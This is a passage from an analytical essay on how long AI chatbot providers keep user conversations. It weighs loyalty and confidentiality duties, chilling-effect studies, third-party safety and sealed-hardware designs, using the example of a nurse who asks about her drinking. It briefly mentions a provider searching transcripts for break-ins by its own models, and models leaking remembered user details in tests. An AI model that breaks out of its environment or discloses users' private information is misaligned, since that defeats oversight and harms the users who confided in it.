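The comparison with doctors works better for an assistant than for Facebook, because an assistant gives individual advice and has to know about the nurse's drinking to give it. But it needs this information only to answer her, and that need doesn't justify using the information later for training or advertising. The problem of divided loyalty remains, especially for assistants that carry ads.

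A law could specify whether a company's duty to its users or to its shareholders comes first. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) note that in healthcare and finance, duties to patients and clients already exist alongside duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. They would let companies use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use. They doubt that courts would impose this without new legislation. The AI AGENT Act, a US bill that was still a discussion draft in August 2026, would forbid agents to benefit their provider at the user's expense.

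But loyalty alone doesn't require a company to remember less. Lange also describes a duty of care, under which a company must look for harms that users can't see themselves, such as delusions that grow over several weeks while the assistant keeps agreeing. A company that could detect this and doesn't look has failed in its duty, whatever happens to the user. Lange admits that this obligation to know "is also a form of power over the user". A loyal company could therefore keep a lot of text for the nurse's own good. The case for keeping less has to rest on the chance that the company won't stay loyal, or that somebody else will get the records.

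### Later owners and later governments

*Fiduciaries* (2020), a law blog's post on a later essay by Balkin, presents his answer to the first danger. He proposes that the duties follow the data. If another company bought OpenAI, it would owe the nurse the same loyalty over her old chats. That would improve on policies that let user data pass to a successor. But a thief would ignore the duty, and a government could change the law that created it.

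A provider's promises can also change without a new owner, as they did when Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule and when a court suspended OpenAI's deletions. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, an essay in favour of sealed systems, argues that a provider should therefore be able to show that it couldn't betray its users even if compelled. The essay also opposes letting flagged messages leave the sealed hardware for human review, since the nurse couldn't know in advance whether a question about medication would trigger a flag.

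Deletion protects people in a way that no promise can, because a new owner or government can start collecting more data but can't recover what the company has already deleted.

This matters more when one company holds the private thoughts of hundreds of millions of people. Whoever controlled such an archive could search it for the debts, affairs and illnesses of judges, journalists and political opponents. Secret police once needed a large staff to open letters and listen to calls, but a model can now do most of the reading. When Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models, it had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts. If 10,000 judges, journalists and legislators had 500 chats each, searching all their chats would mean reviewing 5 million, fewer than Claude reviewed for Anthropic.

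There is no public evidence that anyone has used an AI company's archive in this way, so the argument is about a possible future. But the ability to do it already exists, and the people whose data is in the archive would probably not find out.

Deleting the archive would remove only part of the company's power. A provider with no records could still influence a billion people through its assistant's answers. Khan and Pozen object that loyalty duties leave a company's market dominance intact, and the same objection applies to deletion.

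Records can also expose an abuse of power. If a provider secretly instructed its assistant to favour one candidate in an election, the stored instructions would be the best evidence. But those instructions belong to the company, so it could keep them for years without keeping the nurse's chats.

### Do people stop asking?

People who expect others to read their words may not ask for help at all. *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997) describes the clearest experiment on this, a randomised trial with 562 pupils at three high schools in California. Each pupil heard a recording of an appointment in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it.

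With either promise, 46.5% of the pupils said they would tell the doctor about sensitive matters such as drug use, compared with 39% without one. With no promise, 53% would go back to the doctor, compared with 62% with a limited promise and 72% with a complete one. The limited promise is the closest to what most chatbots could offer, since their providers report some threats to the police. Chance could explain its nine-point advantage over no promise.

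The trial measured what teenagers said they would do with an imaginary doctor. Studies of real behaviour mostly concern government surveillance. In June 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to reveal how much internet data US intelligence agencies were collecting. Afterwards, US searches for terms likely to interest the government, such as "dirty bomb", fell by about 5%, according to the Brennan Center's *What Americans Actually Do When Government Watching*. One of the two researchers behind that result says in Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* that she had expected no effect.

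In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney counted visits to 48 English-language Wikipedia pages on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months. Average monthly views fell 19% after the June 2013 revelations, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million. Penney also compared the trends before and after that month and estimated an immediate loss of almost a million views, about a third of the previous month's total. Traffic then resumed its earlier growth.

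Two wars in Gaza had distorted the figures by sending huge numbers of readers to the page on Hamas. Without that page, the sudden drop was about 24%, and the later trend changed from a gain of 41,000 views a month to a loss of 26,000. With the page included, there was still a sudden drop but no lasting decline. Penney had no true control group, because the news could have affected every internet user. Penney also cites work by Sören Preibusch on Bing searches and the anonymous browser Tor, which found that changes in behaviour faded quickly.

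These results carry over to chatbots only loosely. Few people need to read about terrorism, while the nurse has a strong reason to ask about drinking. But she also has more to lose, because her question reveals more about her than reading an encyclopedia article would. Research on mental health tools confirms that people care about privacy. *Factors Influencing the Initiation and Continued Engagement of Digital Mental Health Tools*, a review of earlier research, found privacy concerns in 15 studies and praise for anonymity or confidentiality in seven, though neither count shows how many people avoided the tools.

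Deterrence also depends on what people believe. If a company cuts its retention period from 30 days to seven without anyone noticing, people won't speak more freely. One widely reported arrest, like the one in Florida, could discourage more people than any privacy policy. Many people already tell chatbots intimate things, either because they accept the risk or because they don't know about it. If they don't know, more of them will be deterred as they find out.

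Even a small deterrent effect could matter. If a million people a week would ask an assistant about suicidal thoughts and monitoring deterred 1% of them, 10,000 people a week wouldn't ask. By comparison, OpenAI referred about 15 people a week to the police in the summer of 2026. Preventing one killing may matter more than thousands of conversations, so these numbers don't settle the question. But a provider that counts only its referrals leaves out a possible harm, and it can't find that harm in its logs because people who never ask leave no record.

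A provider could run an experiment to measure how storage affects what users hold back. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) varied whether a chatbot introduced itself as a friendly stranger or as a companion that would get to know the user. A provider could instead vary the storage by giving a sealed mode to a random half of a group of volunteers. The provider would tell everyone truthfully what it keeps and later ask them in an anonymous survey what they had held back.

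### People who never agreed

The first argument for remembering more is that a user's privacy can put other people at risk without their agreement. According to Christakis and Swire, victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their families sued OpenAI in California in April 2026. They had no say in the terms between OpenAI and the shooter. The nurse's patients are in a similar position, since a drunk nurse could give one of them the wrong dose.

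Human professionals already make exceptions to confidentiality to protect third parties. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens with violence. Such an exception works only if it doesn't drive away patients whom treatment would have made less dangerous.

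A rough calculation shows the effect on the nurse's patients. Suppose 1,000 nurses who drink before shifts would ask a private assistant for help, and 100 of them would then stop drinking. If monitoring deters a tenth of them from asking, 900 will ask and 90 will stop, which leaves ten more nurses drinking at work. To make up for this, monitoring would have to lead somebody to intervene with more than ten of the 900 who still ask, or about one in 90. If the assistant could help half of those who asked to stop, the figure would be one in 18.

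Monitoring could pass that test if providers reported such nurses to their hospitals. The main providers report threats of serious violence, but their published rules don't call for reporting these nurses. So for now, the patients could lose from the deterrence and gain nothing from the monitoring.

Society loses nothing, however, if someone planning a massacre is discouraged from using a chatbot. The interests of third parties therefore justify a narrow exception for serious violence much better than they justify a general record of everything people admit to.

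Anthropic's second argument for retention is that some harms are too large to discover only after they happen. A company can ban a fraudster after the first fraud, but nobody can undo a pandemic. If stored logs reduced by one in 100,000 the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people, they would save an average of 100 lives a year. A reduction of one in 10 million would save an average of one life a year.

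Nobody knows which figure is closer, and with a large enough disaster this reasoning can justify almost any amount of surveillance. It can also support the case against keeping logs, because there is a small chance that a future government would use them to persecute millions of people. A company that relies on this argument should at least estimate how much protection the logs add beyond its other safeguards.

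The size of the harm is also a reason to detect an attack before it happens, with a classifier that blocks the request or a checklist that links requests over several weeks. A transcript that nobody reads until after the attack can help convict the attacker, but it doesn't save the victims. The size of the harm therefore supports fast detection more than long storage.

The third argument concerns responsibility. A messaging company only carries what other people have written, but a chatbot's answers come from the company's own product. If that product runs in sealed hardware, the company can't inspect the answers. Christakis and Swire sum up the legal danger as "no knowledge, no liability". They also describe a bad incentive for ordinary providers, because monitoring chats more carefully creates more evidence for anyone who sues the company for ignoring a warning. A company worried about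 lawsuits may therefore prefer not to look.

*Meta AI's Incognito Chat* argues that the law should reward sealed systems and not penalise their makers for what they can't see. This is fair when applied to the user's secrets, but it goes too far if it also excuses the company for the model's mistakes. Christakis and Swire suggest moving accountability to the design stage, where the company decides what its model and classifiers will refuse. A court could then ask whether the company had tested its model on questions about alcohol withdrawal and how the model answered.

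Lange's duty to investigate leads to a similar result, because a company can't excuse itself by staying ignorant of something it could have learned. Lange would also make a company that calls monitoring too difficult or expensive prove this to independent reviewers, who would have access to its cost figures and the power to publish. For a sealed chatbot, the same rule would make Meta show it had looked for failures in other ways, such as through tests and paid volunteers.

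### Can training do the work instead?

A company could also try to make the model loyal to users. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how Claude should think and act. It lets businesses restrict what Claude does but not turn it against users. Whatever a business says, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. Claude should also refuse to take part in illegal actions against them, including unauthorised data collection. The 2025 version of OpenAI's similar document, the Model Spec, tells models not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself or act as enforcers of the law or morality.

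These rules still let businesses limit an assistant's loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) cites a Model Spec example in which a model declines to give information about a competitor's product. The paper warns that secret instructions can break the duty of loyalty an agent would owe under agency law, the law on people who act for others. A shopper loses little in this case. If a hospital told its assistant not to discuss outside addiction clinics, the nurse could lose much more, but under Anthropic's rule she would at least learn that she had to ask elsewhere.

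Good training can affect everything the assistant does with what she tells it. A well-trained model wouldn't ask for details it doesn't need, mention her drinking in a letter to her landlord, or email her manager without being asked. Models don't yet behave this way reliably, as the tests of memory leaks showed, but better training could help.

The model can't protect the copy of a message on the server, whatever its values, because it plays no part in saving or releasing that copy. When the nurse sends her message, ordinary software saves it to a database. If the police arrive with a warrant three months later, an employee finds the file and exports it.

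A loyal model might refuse to help someone search an archive for dissidents. Anthropic's constitution says that people who seized power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Refusing could slow the search, but whoever controls the archive could still run a keyword search, retrain the model, or use an open-weight model that complies.

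Training can replace logs more successfully for safety, because a model that refuses an openly harmful request prevents the harm without storing anything. But a provider that relied only on training would miss many of the attackers who split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests.

### Better terms for the hospital than for the nurse

AI companies grant zero data retention (ZDR) mainly to customers with bargaining power. In the summer of 2026, banks could refuse to use Anthropic's strongest models until the company changed its terms. The nurse can only accept ChatGPT's terms or stop using it. OpenAI may store nothing if she asks her question through a hospital chatbot with ZDR, but it will normally keep the same question if she asks ChatGPT at home.

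The difference mattered in the New York Times case, where the order to preserve deleted chats exempted Enterprise and zero-data-retention customers, and all 20 million conversations in the sample came from consumers.

Providers have some good reasons to treat the two groups differently. A business signs a contract and has assets to lose, while anyone can open a free account under a false name. But business customers aren't always safer, as the virus research hidden behind a ZDR service showed.

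Consumers' consent doesn't justify the difference either. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure helps only people who have the time and skill to judge the terms, and a real alternative if they dislike them. Consumers' conversations probably also help improve the models and safeguards that business customers use, so consumers, who have the least privacy, may be supplying much of the safety data for everyone else.

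Sealed consumer modes reverse part of this inequality. A free user of Meta's Incognito Chat has technical protection that a bank lacks if it relies on an ordinary zero-data-retention promise. In return, she gives up memory between chats. The interview study *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management* calls this conflict the "personalization-privacy dilemma". It is probably hardest for people who need long-term support.

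ZDR also protects the hospital more than the nurse, because the hospital can keep and read her conversations. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks proposes that deployers who put an AI system in front of vulnerable users should owe those users duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. Under this proposal, if the hospital offered its staff a chatbot for health advice, it would owe the nurse confidentiality and could not freely pass her question to her manager.
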